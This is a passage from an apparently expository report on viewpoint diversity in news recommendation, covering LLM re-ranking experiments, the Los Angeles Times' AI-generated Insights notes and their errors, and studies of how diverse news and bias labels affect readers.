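With an LLM, a developer can describe the aim in words instead of choosing a formula. Ghasemian and colleagues tried this on YouTube's recommendations, using records of what American adults watched between October 2021 and December 2022. Automated accounts had replayed the viewing and saved the 30 videos that YouTube recommended after each video. In each test, an LLM received short summaries of ten videos that someone had watched in a row and of the 30 candidates, then reordered the candidates. The researchers kept only sessions with plenty of political or social content, which left 9,848 sessions from 97 people. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8.

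One instruction asked the LLMs only for a ranking that matched the viewing history. The main results cover people watching right-leaning videos, because there were too few left-leaning sessions for reliable estimates. In YouTube's own order, a video that shared the session's political side ranked above one that did not 50 per cent of the time. In the LLMs' orders, this happened between 59 and 71 per cent of the time. The ten highest-ranked videos also covered a narrower political range in the LLMs' orders, and their entropy, a measure of evenness, fell from 1.51 to about 1.3.

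A much simpler program, which compared the videos' texts numerically without an LLM, put agreeing videos first 69 per cent of the time. Matching videos closely to past viewing seems to narrow the range of viewpoints whether or not an LLM does it, probably because people on the same political side use similar language.

The researchers then told the LLMs to broaden the range of topics and political views while staying relevant, and to rank conspiratorial or extreme videos lower. Videos that agreed with the viewer lost most of their advantage, and the political range widened again, but only to about that of YouTube's original order. The differences from that order were +0.04, +0.05 and −0.05 for the three models, all small enough to be chance. The LLMs' lists also lost most of their gain in relevance, though they still matched viewers' interests about as well as YouTube's or slightly better.

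The same instruction did improve on YouTube's ranking in one respect, since all three models placed conspiratorial and extreme videos lower. "Broaden the range" may be harder to follow because it doesn't specify a mix. A quota of two supporters and two opponents can be checked by counting, but checking whether a list is more diverse requires first choosing a measure of diversity.

Two further experiments separated topic from politics, using artificial viewing histories about abortion, immigration or elections. In one, all the candidate videos were on the same topic as the history but came from across the political range. All the models favoured videos on the viewer's side. When the history consisted of strongly conservative videos on immigration, for example, similar videos ranked above the others 80 to 89 per cent of the time. A newspaper page with columns for and against the flight tax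 resembles this test, so an LLM told only to personalise would probably rank the columns that agree with Ingrid higher.

In the other experiment, the only candidate videos on the viewer's topic came from the opposite side, and the videos that agreed with the viewer were about something else. On abortion and immigration, the LLMs prioritized topic over viewpoint, so they ranked the opposing videos higher. On elections, they tended to favor videos from the viewer's side. An LLM may therefore unintentionally show readers opposing views on a subject with clear boundaries, if the pool contains little else on that subject.

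The results also depended on the model. When the researchers explicitly asked for partisan content in the artificial sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol declined 590 of 600 requests, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen3.8 complied. With the plain instruction to personalise, those two models moved conspiratorial videos up for viewers who had watched such videos before, but GPT-5.6 Sol did not. The researchers could not tell why. A publisher that switched models could therefore get a different list from the same instruction, and would need to repeat its tests after each switch.

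### How far to stretch each reader

With all these methods, someone has to decide how much diversity to ask for. Tintarev and colleagues set λ to 0.75 by default and let users change it. In *Are we human, or are we users?*, Reuver, Mattis and colleagues (2021) propose that the software estimate the right amount for each person. They call a person's acceptance of diversity their "latitude of diversity", and want the recommender to choose articles at its edge, as far from the reader's own views as they will still engage with.

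For example, a closed-minded extremist and an open-minded moderate would get different recommendations. Moderate articles might enrage the extremist and drive them away from the news source, so the recommender would offer articles slightly less extreme than their usual choice. The moderate could get a much wider range. To find each reader's limit, the software would place readers and articles in the same semantic space, where distance stands for difference of view. It would then learn the limit from past behaviour, or from a button for saying that an article went too far. The limit could change with mood, interest and purpose, since someone checking headlines on a bus may want something different from someone preparing for a debate.

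Reuver, Mattis and colleagues propose a research agenda and did not build or test the recommender. In practice, reading behaviour is a poor measure of tolerance for other views. Ingrid may skip a column against the flight tax because she disagrees, because the headline is dull or because her bus has arrived. Distances between texts also depend on both subject and position, so a defence of the wind farm written for engineers could fall at the edge of Ingrid's range, while an opponent's column in familiar words seems close to her.

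The proposal also conflicts with part of the purpose of deliberation, because the people least willing to hear opposing arguments would see the fewest of them. A recommender that always stayed within their limits might never widen those limits. Reuver, Mattis and colleagues leave open how far software should deliberately encourage readers to become more open over time. The argument for the proposal is that an article nobody opens adds nothing to deliberation, however well it balances the page. This argument is strong if readers are in fact put off by views far from their own, which is an empirical question.

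Adjusting the amount of viewpoint diversity for each reader also requires a profile of that reader's views and limits. Reuver, Mattis and colleagues point out that a publisher could use the same profile to manipulate readers for commercial or political ends. Steering people without telling them may also limit their autonomy. Openness about the method would help, but the researchers see a tension, because readers who can adjust the setting can turn down the views they like least.

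The alternative is to give every reader the same varied selection, with no personalisation, as in earlier work that Earl and colleagues describe. This suits Habermas's wish for a shared debate before a vote, and it needs no reader profiles. Its weakness is that it ignores what each reader already knows or will open.

### What publishers use

Publishers have put little of this into daily use. The Blendle test of Mulder's method ran for two weeks. In early 2025 the Dutch site NU.nl tried removing near-duplicates from its lists, which is the original purpose of MMR and does not take viewpoints into account. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Recommenders with Values*, BBC staff describe recommenders across the broadcaster's online services that aim primarily to match each user with relevant and engaging content. ALAIT (2024), an Austrian project on AI, reports that the Austrian public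 broadcaster ORF recommends programmes on its video platform and that its Finnish counterpart, Yle, was developing a "public service algorithm". *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) also compares systems for video on demand, where the task is to spread viewers across a catalogue of programmes.

The closest match for news is the Public Service Algorithm, which European public broadcasters developed together. According to YepNews' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, an LLM reads every article in a shared collection and scores it from 0 to 5 on four values: relevance across borders, constructive answers, in-depth analysis and diversity. Editors can see the criteria behind each score and change the score, and their corrections help improve the system. YepNews, a news site that takes in thousands of articles a day, is testing the use of the scores to preselect articles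 for its page. It describes the algorithm to readers in *How we use AI*.

*Public Service Algorithm* (Mel and Noir, 2025) compared the scores of several LLMs with those of experienced editors from European public broadcasters and found "a promising alignment". This supports using an LLM to sort articles that editors have no time to read, but it is weaker evidence about the range of views on the page. For YepNews, diversity means giving room to voices that people seldom hear, which is closer to what critical theorists want than to the equal room for each position that a deliberative recommender needs.

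The algorithm also scores each article by itself, whereas MMR and quotas compare an article with the others in the list. Ten articles could each score 5 for diversity because each interviews a fisherman who opposes the wind farm. An editor would have to read all ten together to notice that they make the same case, or the software would need a step that compares them.

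## Showing political labels and opposing views beside an article

A publisher can also add information to articles without changing their order. It can label an article's political leaning or attach a short summary of opposing views, usually written by an LLM. Re-ranking can move a column against the flight tax to second place on Ingrid's page, but she still has to open it. A summary under the column she is already reading takes her only a few seconds. The software can also take the opposing view from other publications, so the newspaper doesn't need to have published both sides.

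The Los Angeles Times introduced both features in March 2025, and the difficulties it ran into are well documented.

### Insights at the Los Angeles Times

Patrick Soon-Shiong, a doctor who made his fortune in medical technology, bought the Los Angeles Times in 2018. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, he stopped its editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris. Three board members resigned in protest, and an estimated 20,000 subscribers cancelled. He gave his reasons that December in an interview with the newspaper, *Patrick Soon-Shiong’s controversial shakeup at the L.A. Times* (2024). He thought a newspaper could survive only if it was not "an echo chamber of one side", that more varied opinion would attract readers, and that the country had become too polarised. Critics accused him of trying to please Donald Trump, which he denied.

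He planned a "bias meter" at the top of each opinion piece, placing it on a scale from "far left" to "far right". Readers would be able to press a button to see other viewpoints compiled by an AI system. He was already asking his editors for opposing views. When they were about to publish an editorial arguing that Trump's cabinet nominees should go through full Senate confirmation, he insisted on a companion piece defending the opposite view. The editors had no time to produce one, so they dropped the editorial and ran a commentary on another subject.

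The feature launched on 3 March 2025 under a different name, Insights. Soon-Shiong announced it in *A letter to readers* (2025), together with a "Voices" label for anything written from a point of view, including columns, reviews and news commentary. Insights appears on some Voices pieces but not on news reports. It gives each piece a political rating, summarises the piece's ideas and lists different views on the topic, with links to sources.

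The five ratings are Left, Center Left, Center, Center Right and Right. According to TheWrap's *LA Times Embraces AI to Give ‘Political Rating’ Bias Meter*, the Californian AI company Particle.news supplies them, while the AI search company Perplexity identifies the ideas in each piece and finds the links. No journalist checks the results before publication. Soon-Shiong writes in his letter that the editorial staff do not create the analysis, and he asks readers to report errors.

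The staff union objected to this arrangement. Its vice chair, Matt Hamilton, doubted that analysis "unvetted by editorial staff" would do much to increase trust in the media. Gizmodo's *LA Times Will Label Opinion Articles With AI-Powered ‘Bias Meter’* reports that the union did not necessarily object to showing readers other opinions, but thought AI was the wrong way to do it. Hamilton also said that the newspaper could have spent the money on its reporters, who had received no cost-of-living increase since 2021.

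### The Klan note

On 25 February the columnist Gustavo Arellano had written about Anaheim, which removed Ku Klux Klan members from its city council a century earlier, as an example of how to fight white supremacy. Under the heading for different views, Insights added that local historical accounts occasionally described the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" reacting to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement". Ryan Mac of The New York Times was the first journalist to notice the note. The newspaper removed Insights from the column on 4 March, one day after the launch, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*.

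Many reports of the affair left out the end of the sentence, "minimizing its ideological threat", as Arellano himself pointed out a few days later. Those words make the sentence a criticism of the accounts it describes. The managing editor, Hector Becerra, also denied that the note had defended the Klan, and said people misread it because its wording was so passive and backwards.

They are right about the sentence, but its position on the page also mattered. A reader who finds it under a heading for different views will take it as an alternative to Arellano's opinion. The full sentence isn't one, since Arellano could easily agree that some local histories play down the Klan.

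### What became of the bias meter

The Los Angeles Times never launched the "bias meter" that Soon-Shiong had described in December 2024, but it kept using Insights on opinion pieces. "Thank God there is no real bias meter," Becerra told a staff meeting on 4 April 2025. Journalists often called Insights a "bias meter", which made it hard to tell what the newspaper had abandoned. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has ‘Moved On’ From AI-Driven Bias Meter* needed a clarification on this point.

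The two differ less than Becerra's relief suggests, because Insights also places each piece between left and right, though readers have to click a button to see where. In July 2026 the newspaper's page about the feature, *L.A. Times Insights*, still described it in the present tense. That is the latest evidence that the feature is running, but the page could have stayed up after the feature ended.

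### Wrong labels

AllSides, a company that rates news outlets, compared the newspaper's ratings of 33 articles with its own. It rated more than a third of them further left than Insights had. AllSides's chief executive, John Gable, blamed the difference on the left-wing bias of AI systems, and thought the ratings made the newspaper look more balanced than it was.

AllSides sells ratings, and Gable recommends its products in the same article. AllSides also worked with the newspaper from November 2024 to February 2025, and Insights then launched without AllSides's technology. Gable doesn't explain how AllSides chose the 33 articles, how far apart the ratings were or how many articles AllSides placed further right than Insights did. Two careful people using five categories would also disagree fairly often. Even so, if most of the disagreements ran in one direction, the newspaper should have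 people with different political views rate its opinion pieces blind.

Matt Lewis, who calls himself a Reagan Republican, wrote a column arguing that callousness was central to the second Trump administration, and Insights rated it centre-left. "I guess I'm a center-left columnist," he told the Associated Press, in a story that Click2Houston published as *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*. "At least for a week." AllSides's human reviewers had similar trouble with The Bulwark, which suggests that the left–right scale itself is at fault and that better software would not have solved the problem.

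### Poor sources, invented critics and views without holders

An accurate summary can still mislead if its source is poor. Some local histories may well have played down the Klan, as the note on Arellano's column claimed. An editor would want to check who wrote them, when, and whether historians still accept them, and might then leave them out. Software that only has to find a different view can include them without these checks.

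According to another Insights note on the same column, critics thought that attention to the Klan's past distracted from Anaheim's present identity as a diverse city. The note named no critics. Somebody may have made the complaint, but a format that requires opposing views will tend to produce them whether or not anybody holds them, and few people would publicly defend the Klan's place on a city council. Gizmodo also cites a Guardian report that some of the "contrasting" views Insights offered had appeared in the articles. A publisher can reduce such padding by letting the software leave the section empty.

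Other notes described views that people do hold, but without naming those people or giving their reasons. When David Helvarg wrote about possible cuts to the American agency for weather and ocean research, the Insights note said that Trump's supporters saw the cuts as part of a broader effort to shrink government and end "programs deemed nonessential". The note doesn't explain why anyone thinks this research is nonessential, which is what a reader of Helvarg's column would need to weigh.

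Adding a name without checking it can do more harm than leaving it out. The New York Times printed an AI tool's summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, the Canadian Conservative leader, as a quotation from him and later issued a correction, the Columbia Journalism Review reports.

In the invented debate about the flight tax, suppose a northern resident writes in Ingrid's newspaper that the tax is unfair to hospital patients. A note in the style of Insights might read "Supporters argue that the tax aligns with broader climate goals." A better note would include the transport minister's argument that people who fly should help pay for the railway, and the minister's estimate that the tax will raise 2 billion kroner a year. Ingrid would then know who disagrees with the resident and why. She might also notice that the minister's argument does not address the resident's objection, because patients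 in the north have no train.

### The case for showing the other side

Apart from the rating, Lewis liked Insights, which he said gave readers more context and "very fair" counterpoints. Soon-Shiong drew on the newspaper's mission statement to argue that laying out different arguments helps readers think through complicated questions. People who have seen only one side of a case are poorly placed to judge it, and many will not look for the other side themselves.

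*ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) provides some evidence for this last claim. It reports a survey of 40 people, done before building a tool for reading opinion pieces. A few found it hard to imagine what the other side would say, and most of those did not look it up after reading. Respondents also rated possible features from 1 to 5. Counter-arguments averaged 4.24, while a comparison of left and right averaged 3.71, tied for the lowest score. The respondents came from a university and an online gaming group, so they do not represent newspaper readers.

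The survey supports judging Insights' rating and its counter-arguments separately. Mariel Garza, the editorials editor who resigned over the Harris decision, called the idea of a bias meter "kind of an insult to intelligence", and a reader made the same complaint by email. This is a strong objection to the rating, since people who read opinion pages can usually tell which way a column leans, but a weaker one to the counter-arguments, because an intelligent reader may still not know the best reply to an unfamiliar argument.

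Joshua Benton of Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, made a subtler objection to the rating in *There’s another reason the L.A. Times’ AI-generated opinion ratings are bad* (2025). He argues that it makes opinion pieces less persuasive by "increasing the cost of changing your mind". If Ingrid thinks of herself as left-wing and finds a column convincing, a "Right" label makes agreeing with it feel like a step towards the other side. This would be a serious defect for deliberation, because the label would discourage the change of mind that the opposing view is supposed to make possible.

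Others disliked the way the feature treats writers. Walfisz (2025), in *The end of the op-ed*, thought it undermined opinion journalism, and PC Gamer's *The LA Times gives mealy-mouthed AI the last word* complained that software now ends the argument. Newspapers have always printed letters and rival columns, but those have named authors who take responsibility for their mistakes and whom the columnist can answer. Paul Thornton, the LA Times's former letters editor, thought that hiring more journalists would improve the opinion pages more than the feature would.

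### Experiments with labels

A left–right label may also do little to help people notice slanted writing. *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias* (Hinterreiter, 2026) compared six ways of marking bias with 214 American participants. They read nine short news passages about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter, either with one of the six markings or with none. They then read six unmarked passages about abortion and clicked on the words they thought were biased. The researchers scored the answers against words that three experienced annotators had agreed on.

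| What participants had seen on the earlier passages | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 |
| The outlet's place on a five-point left–right scale | 0.45 |
| Biased words highlighted in the text | 0.51 |
| A gauge showing low, medium or high bias | 0.53 |

The difference between showing the left–right scale and showing nothing was small enough to be chance. Highlighting raised the share of biased words people found from 25 to 37 per cent, and the gauge raised it to 38 per cent. Highlighting also made people better at telling biased words from neutral ones, but the gauge may only have led them to mark more words.

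The scale showed the outlet's AllSides rating, while Insights rates each article. The scale was not meant to teach people to spot loaded words, so the result does not prove that it fails to tell readers where a text stands. The experiment also did not test Benton's idea. Participants who saw the scale reported the highest average trust in the passages of any group, which does not suggest that it put them off, but people can trust a passage without being persuaded by it.

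Readers' own politics often mattered more than any marking. Liberals and conservatives were both worse at telling biased words from neutral ones when they agreed with a passage, and the markings did not remove this effect. Labels are therefore least useful on articles that readers agree with and so are most likely to read uncritically.

*Enhancing Media Literacy* (2024) reports that people trained with automatic bias labels also became better at detecting bias, though people trained with human labels did even better. Highlighting phrases again worked best. The learning effect was weaker when the display marked politicised word use as well as biased phrases.

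Software can rewrite slanted text instead of labelling it. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, tested this on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal American channel. In the first experiment, an LLM replaced emotive words with milder ones, but this did not change conservative readers' judgements. In the second, the LLM also reframed the issue. Conservatives found these headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and were more willing to consider the perspective behind them, while liberals did not react against the new versions. A publisher would have to decide whether a columnist is still the author of an argument that software has reframed.

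Feroz and Kunst also had six LLMs simulate the participants. The milder words changed the responses of all six models but had no effect on people. Three models predicted that liberals would dislike the reframed headlines, but liberals did not. A newspaper therefore cannot safely use an LLM to estimate how readers will respond to its notes, and would have to ask them.

### Experiments with generated counter-arguments

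Pitre and Luther's tool, ArguMentor, works more closely with the text than Insights does. One LLM finds and highlights the claims in an opinion piece, and another writes a rebuttal to each, which appears beside the text. Insights lists different views on a column's topic, but these may not address its argument. When Lewis wrote about callousness, for example, one of the replies was that restricting birthright citizenship corrects the exploitation of loopholes.

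In the test, 24 people each read one opinion piece without the tool and another with it. After using it, they wrote 60 to 250 per cent more counter-arguments, depending on the subject. Their scores on reasoning questions rose from 60 to 78 per cent. Three expert debaters compared pairs of counter-arguments, and in the 35 cases where they all agreed, they preferred the one written after using the tool 71 per cent of the time.

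Everybody read without the tool first, so some of the gain could come from practice. People also spent longer with the tool, and produced about as many counter-arguments per minute as before. They could have written down rebuttals they had just read, although Pitre and Luther observed that most added reasoning of their own. Some of the rebuttals were weak or vague. One participant said a weak one had still prompted him to think of better ones. A newspaper's readers may be less forgiving, because the weak rebuttal appears under the newspaper's name and nobody has asked them to improve on it. The participants gave the tool only 2.88 out of 5 when asked about using it daily, mainly because it takes time to read.

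Generated text can also sway readers. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw imitation search results on four disputed issues, some with an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, those who saw one shifted their attitudes, intentions and policy support towards its position. A summary attached to a column could likewise offset the columnist's influence, as Soon-Shiong intended. But if the same software writes summaries for thousands of columns and its errors lean one way, it could sway a newspaper's whole readership, not just one columnist's readers.

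AI assistants can also argue with the reader. ArguMentor included a chatbot that took the opposite side, but participants used it little, partly because it was slow and the articles did not interest them enough. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) tested whether writing political arguments with an AI partner reduced the gap between people's feelings towards their own party's supporters and the other party's. When people argued for what they already believed, the gap shrank slightly more for those with an AI partner than for those without one, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058). When they had to argue for the opposing side, the partner made no detectable difference.

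## What diverse news does to readers

A column against the flight tax can affect Ingrid only if she opens it. Advocates of diverse recommendation hope that reading it will make her better informed, more tolerant of opponents or less hostile to them. Fairly large tests on live news sites have examined whether people read varied lists. There is much less evidence that such lists change people, and the best-known result on tolerance comes from a group of 28 people.

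### Clicks on varied lists

Mulder and colleagues tested their re-ranker on 2,076 Blendle users who often followed recommendations. Six days a week for two weeks, the researchers chose two articles from these users' homepages and put three recommended opinion pieces on the same topic below each. Half the users got the most relevant pieces, and the other half got the pieces the re-ranker scored as most diverse, with no weight on relevance. The researchers had prepared four topics, but the pandemic dominated the news, so 18 of the 24 articles were about the coronavirus and none was about Black Lives Matter.

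| Among users who finished the article above | Most relevant pieces | Most diverse pieces |
|---|---|---|
| Average click-through rate of a single piece | 11% | 8.7% |
| Clicks on the set of three, per 100 users | 31 | 25 |

Full diversification appears to have reduced clicks by about a fifth. Both rows, which count the same clicks in two ways, show a drop of that size, and the difference in the second row was statistically significant, though the difference in the first could be chance. Mulder and colleagues conclude that the two groups read in largely comparable ways, and people who opened a piece were about as likely to finish it or mark it as a favourite in either group. The loss of clicks is modest for software that ignored relevance. A milder setting would probably lose fewer, but the researchers had no time to test one.

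Users in the diversified group opened pieces with a thumbnail picture 3.1 per cent more often than pieces without one, and their clicks rose with the number of hearts, Blendle's mark for a favourite (a correlation of 0.57). Neither pattern was significant in the other group. People may rely more on such cues when a headline does not obviously continue what they have just read. However, the researchers did not assign pictures or hearts at random, and better articles may get more hearts. A newspaper could easily test the effect of pictures by adding them to a random half of its opposing columns.

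When Verachtert and colleagues diversified the lists on NU.nl by removing near-duplicates, the click-through rate rose from 11.61 to 11.91 per cent. In the later survey, readers also rated the diversified lists as more relevant, at 3.69 out of 5 against 3.38. A cruder method, which took one article from each section of the site in turn, cut the click-through rate to 10.74 per cent. The site has only six sections, so lists of five included articles from sections that a reader cared little about.

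Both sites tested variety of topics, so neither result shows whether a supporter of the flight tax will open a column against it. Liu and colleagues came closer to testing this in experiments on their imitation of YouTube. Committed viewers preferred their own side only slightly, so many watched videos from the other side.

### Noticing a second opinion

In *Does News Diversity Work Among Audiences?*, Hendrickx, Beckers and Van Droogenbroeck (2026) showed 208 Flemish adults invented news reports about Belgium's debate over reparations for its colonial rule in Congo and about new tax rules for Airbnb landlords. Each report had a version with no opinions, one with an opinion in favour, one with an opinion against, and one with both. Participants recognised the two-sided version as more diverse than the others, but they rated the one-sided versions as no less diverse than the version without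 opinions. Because they did not notice when a report left out a view, a publisher cannot count on readers to complain about a one-sided page.

Readers found the report with both views no more credible than the one without opinions. On Airbnb, these two versions scored the same on a five-point scale, and both one-sided versions scored about a third of a point lower. On Congo, which divided people more, the more readers opposed the aims of the parliamentary commission, the more credible they found the report that argued against it. The two-sided report scored higher than one that contradicted the reader and slightly lower than one that agreed with them. Five in six participants had been through higher education, so they may have been unusually alert.

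*Diverse news, diverse perceptions?* (Beckers, 2025) describes a larger test with 987 people who matched the Flemish population in age, gender and education. They read news reports about higher delivery charges for parcels and more places for asylum seekers. The reports quoted an expert, a representative of a civil society group, or both, and included support for the proposal, opposition to it, or both. Readers noticed additional speakers more than additional opinions. They found a report in which both speakers criticised the proposal as diverse as one in which the speakers disagreed. Neither additional speakers nor additional opinions made a report seem more credible.

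The opinions did influence readers. Beckers asked how strongly they supported the proposal, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.72 after a report in favour and 3.12 after a report against. After a two-sided report it was 3.53, almost the same as after a report with no opinions (3.54). A reader who opens only one column on a balanced page is therefore probably influenced as if the page were one-sided.

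The averages don't show that people on the left supported both proposals more than people on the right did, and that this gap was slightly larger after two-sided reports. Beckers suggests that people took up the arguments that suited them. The statistical evidence is borderline (p = 0.050), and Beckers measured opinions only once, after the reading, so this is weak evidence that balance polarises. Beckers also points out that seeing one counter-argument once is unlikely to move anybody to the middle.

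### Five weeks with a Swiss app

The main evidence that diverse recommendations make people more tolerant comes from Heitz and colleagues' experimental news app. They recruited 265 people in German-speaking Switzerland for five weeks. The control group saw the newest articles first. Of two smaller groups of equal size, one got articles that matched their own politics, and the other got articles from across the political spectrum, with a few more from the centre. Only people who had used the app for at least three hours, or had rated many articles, received the final survey. This left 88, 35 and 28 people in the three groups.

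The survey asked how much people agreed with the statement "I can relate to opinions that differ from my own political views." People shown the diverse list agreed more than those shown the newest articles first, and Heitz and colleagues report that this was especially true of conservatives. The groups did not differ in how much they used the app, how useful they found the news, how politically knowledgeable they felt or how much they took part in politics.

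The published coefficients support a weaker conclusion. In the statistical model, each person has a position from 0 (conservative) to 1 (liberal). On a five-point scale, the estimated effect of the diverse list, compared with a list that shows the newest articles first, is 1.44 minus 2.57 times that position.

| Reader's position | Estimated effect on tolerance |
|---|---|
| 0 (most conservative) | +1.44 |
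| 0.25 | +0.80 |
| 0.5 | +0.16 |
| 0.75 | −0.48 |
| 1 (most liberal) | −1.12 |

The estimated gain in tolerance is large for a reader at the conservative end of the scale, close to zero for one in the middle, and negative for a strongly liberal one. Heitz and colleagues write only that the gain was lower for liberals. None of these estimates is precise, because the group had 28 people, and few of them may have been near either end of the scale. But the coefficients do not show a general rise in tolerance.

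There are other reasons to be cautious about the tolerance result. Heitz and colleagues did not measure tolerance at the start, so the diverse group may have included more tolerant people by chance. They also examined seven outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. The diverse list also barely changed what people read. On a political map with axes from −1 to +1, the articles people opened were on average 0.43 from their own position in the diverse group and 0.35 in the group that saw the newest articles first. The app drew on outlets from across the political spectrum, so even the newest-first feed was varied, and participants perceived no difference in diversity between the groups. Such a small change in reading is unlikely to cause a large change in tolerance.

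People with the diverse list tended to want more news with opposing views (p = 0.054), and people with the matching list wanted more news with majority views. If this result holds up, it may mean that readers come to like what the recommender gives them. A two-week test based on clicks would then lead publishers to underestimate how well a diverse list does in the long run.

### Small parties before an election

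Heitz, Lischka and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Diversity for News Recommendations*, used a similar app during the campaign for the state election in Lower Saxony, Germany, on 9 October 2022. Universität Hamburg's *When AI Selects Political News* describes the original plan. Participants would read six newspapers in the app for the four weeks before the vote. One group would see the parties in proportion to their poll ratings, another would see every party equally often, and a third would see more of the three largest parties. The researchers recognised that showing every party equally often might win votes for small parties, so they planned to make the third group 1.4 times as large as each of the others to avoid influencing the election.

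*When Recommender Systems Select Political News* (Lischka, Heitz and colleagues, 2023) compares 65 people who saw the news as the newspapers published it with 78 people whose app gave priority to news about small parties. The second group read more about the Greens, the Liberals and the smallest parties. The groups also differed in what they knew about the Liberals and the far right, but not in their party preferences. More people voted for the Social Democrats in one group than in the other, but this was explained by party preference, not the app.

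The experiment shows that a recommender can change what people learn during a campaign. That knowledge was mainly about small parties' candidates, though, and someone can recognise a candidate without knowing what she proposes or why. Heitz, Lischka and colleagues also found that heavy reading about a party can change the direction of people's attitudes to its issues. This is harder to interpret because people chose how much to read, and those already warming to a party may have read more about it.

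### One session with 715 readers

Mattis, Masur and colleagues (2024), in *It ain't easy*, tested two other qualities that democratic theorists want in news. They varied how many alternative voices the news contained (few, some or many) and how activating its language was. They preregistered the experiment, assigned 715 people to the six combinations, and after a single session measured their support for policies, tolerance of political outcomes, tolerance of outgroups and political participation.

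In *It ain't easy*, diversity had at best very small effects on these outcomes once the analysis controlled for people's background and attitudes. The most extreme diversification may also have made readers less satisfied. This matters because dissatisfied readers can leave, and a recommender cannot help people who no longer use it.

### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments differ in so many ways that their results do not contradict each other. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the smallest difference between two groups that each experiment would detect four times out of five. It is measured in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers usually vary.

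| Experiment | Length | Groups compared | What the researchers varied | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss app | Five weeks | 28 and 88 | Politics of an article's usual readers | 0.6 |
| Lower Saxony app | Four weeks | 78 and 65 | Room for small parties | 0.5 |
| Mattis and colleagues | One session | About 238 each | Alternative voices | 0.25 |

These are large differences by the standards of media research. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in opinion of only 0.12 standard deviations on X, and they needed thousands of participants to detect it. A newspaper would need about 1,100 people in each group to detect an effect of that size reliably. A small experiment that finds a significant effect has usually overestimated it, because only a large estimate can reach significance with so few people. This probably helps explain the Swiss result.

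The studies also measured different things. Heitz and colleagues asked people to judge how well they could relate to other opinions, while Mattis and colleagues measured tolerance of outcomes and of outgroups separately. Ingrid might understand why someone opposes the flight tax and still be furious if parliament rejects it. Readers could therefore improve on the Swiss question without becoming more tolerant of either outcomes or outgroups.

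None of the experiments varied the range of reasons, which matters most to deliberation. The Swiss software scored articles by their readers, the German software looked for party names, and Mattis and colleagues changed who spoke and in what tone. Weak results from any of these do not show that better arguments would also fail. An experiment's length could also matter, since one session is too short for habits to form, but more people drop out of longer experiments.

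### Whether opposing views backfire

For some years the main objection to diverse recommendation was that opposing views might push people further apart. This objection owes much to an experiment published in 2018 by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues. They paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from politicians, commentators and news organisations on the opposing political side. Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. Democrats who followed the conservative account moved slightly to the left, but that shift could have been due to chance.

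Later experiments have mostly failed to find this backfire effect. Andreu Casas, Ericka Menchen-Trevino and Magdalena Wojcieszak (2022) encouraged Americans to read extremely partisan news from the other side and found little sign of it. Ro'ee Levy (2021) offered Facebook users subscriptions to news outlets on one side or the other. People who got news from the opposing side felt less negative towards that party, but their political opinions did not change. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta cut the posts from like-minded sources by about a third in the feeds of more than 23,000 Facebook users. They detected no change in any of eight measures of political attitudes after three months.

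Bail's account may have provoked people because short messages from the other party's politicians contain more attack than argument, unlike a reasoned column about the flight tax. Heitz and colleagues suggest another explanation, that their own participants may not have reacted this way because they did not know an algorithm was choosing their articles. If diverse recommendations worked only when readers were unaware of the algorithm, publishers would have to choose between being open with readers and being effective. But Heitz and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Wojcieszak and colleagues in which automated recommendations made people more open to opposing messages even though they knew about the automation.

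Publishers therefore have little reason to fear that opposing columns will radicalise their readers, or to expect large benefits from publishing them. In most of these experiments, people encountered more of the other side's views for weeks or months and kept their opinions.

### A small part of people's time online

One reason for the weak effects is that people spend little time on news. Two experiments changed how much news people consumed but let them choose the articles. In the United States, researchers offered some of 803 participants an incentive to avoid news for a week. In Poland, they offered some of 939 participants an incentive to consume more news for two weeks. Neither change had a detectable effect on political knowledge, participation or support for compromise. Dislike of the other side fell slightly in Poland on one measure, but not on the others.

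The participants' browsing records help to explain this, since only about 3 per cent of the pages they visited belonged to news sites. The incentives also changed their browsing only a little. The Americans who were supposed to avoid news still visited news sites 3.9 times a day, compared with 5.2 times in the other group. A newspaper's recommender has even less influence, since it rearranges part of one site within that 3 per cent.

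Surveys can give a more hopeful picture. In an American survey of 1,262 people, supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump disagreed less about measures against Covid-19 if they followed a wide variety of news. But the survey took place at a single point in time, and people with moderate opinions may choose more varied news. Only an experiment can separate this from an effect of the news itself.

### Hostility may matter more than balance

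Changing a feed can measurably affect how people feel about the other party when the change targets hostility. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues had 1,256 X users install a browser extension for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An LLM found posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and the extension moved them down the feed for some people and up for others. On a 0–100 scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party than those with an unchanged feed, and people who saw more felt about two points colder.

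Two points is a small change, but the experiment lasted only ten days, and the software did not try to balance left and right. The result gives some support to the calm tone that Helberger recommends for a deliberative list, at least if the aim is to reduce affective polarisation. It also suggests a risk in the critical model, which makes room for provocation. The important distinction is probably between anger at a policy and contempt for the people who support it. The northern resident's furious account of a cancelled hospital flight expresses anger at a policy, and software that demoted every angry article would wrongly demote it.

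Reordering hostile posts on X also differs from recommending news. Most newspapers publish little open hatred of one party's voters, so they would gain less from ranking it lower. Their comment sections may be a better place to try the method.

### Hearing the other side and taking part

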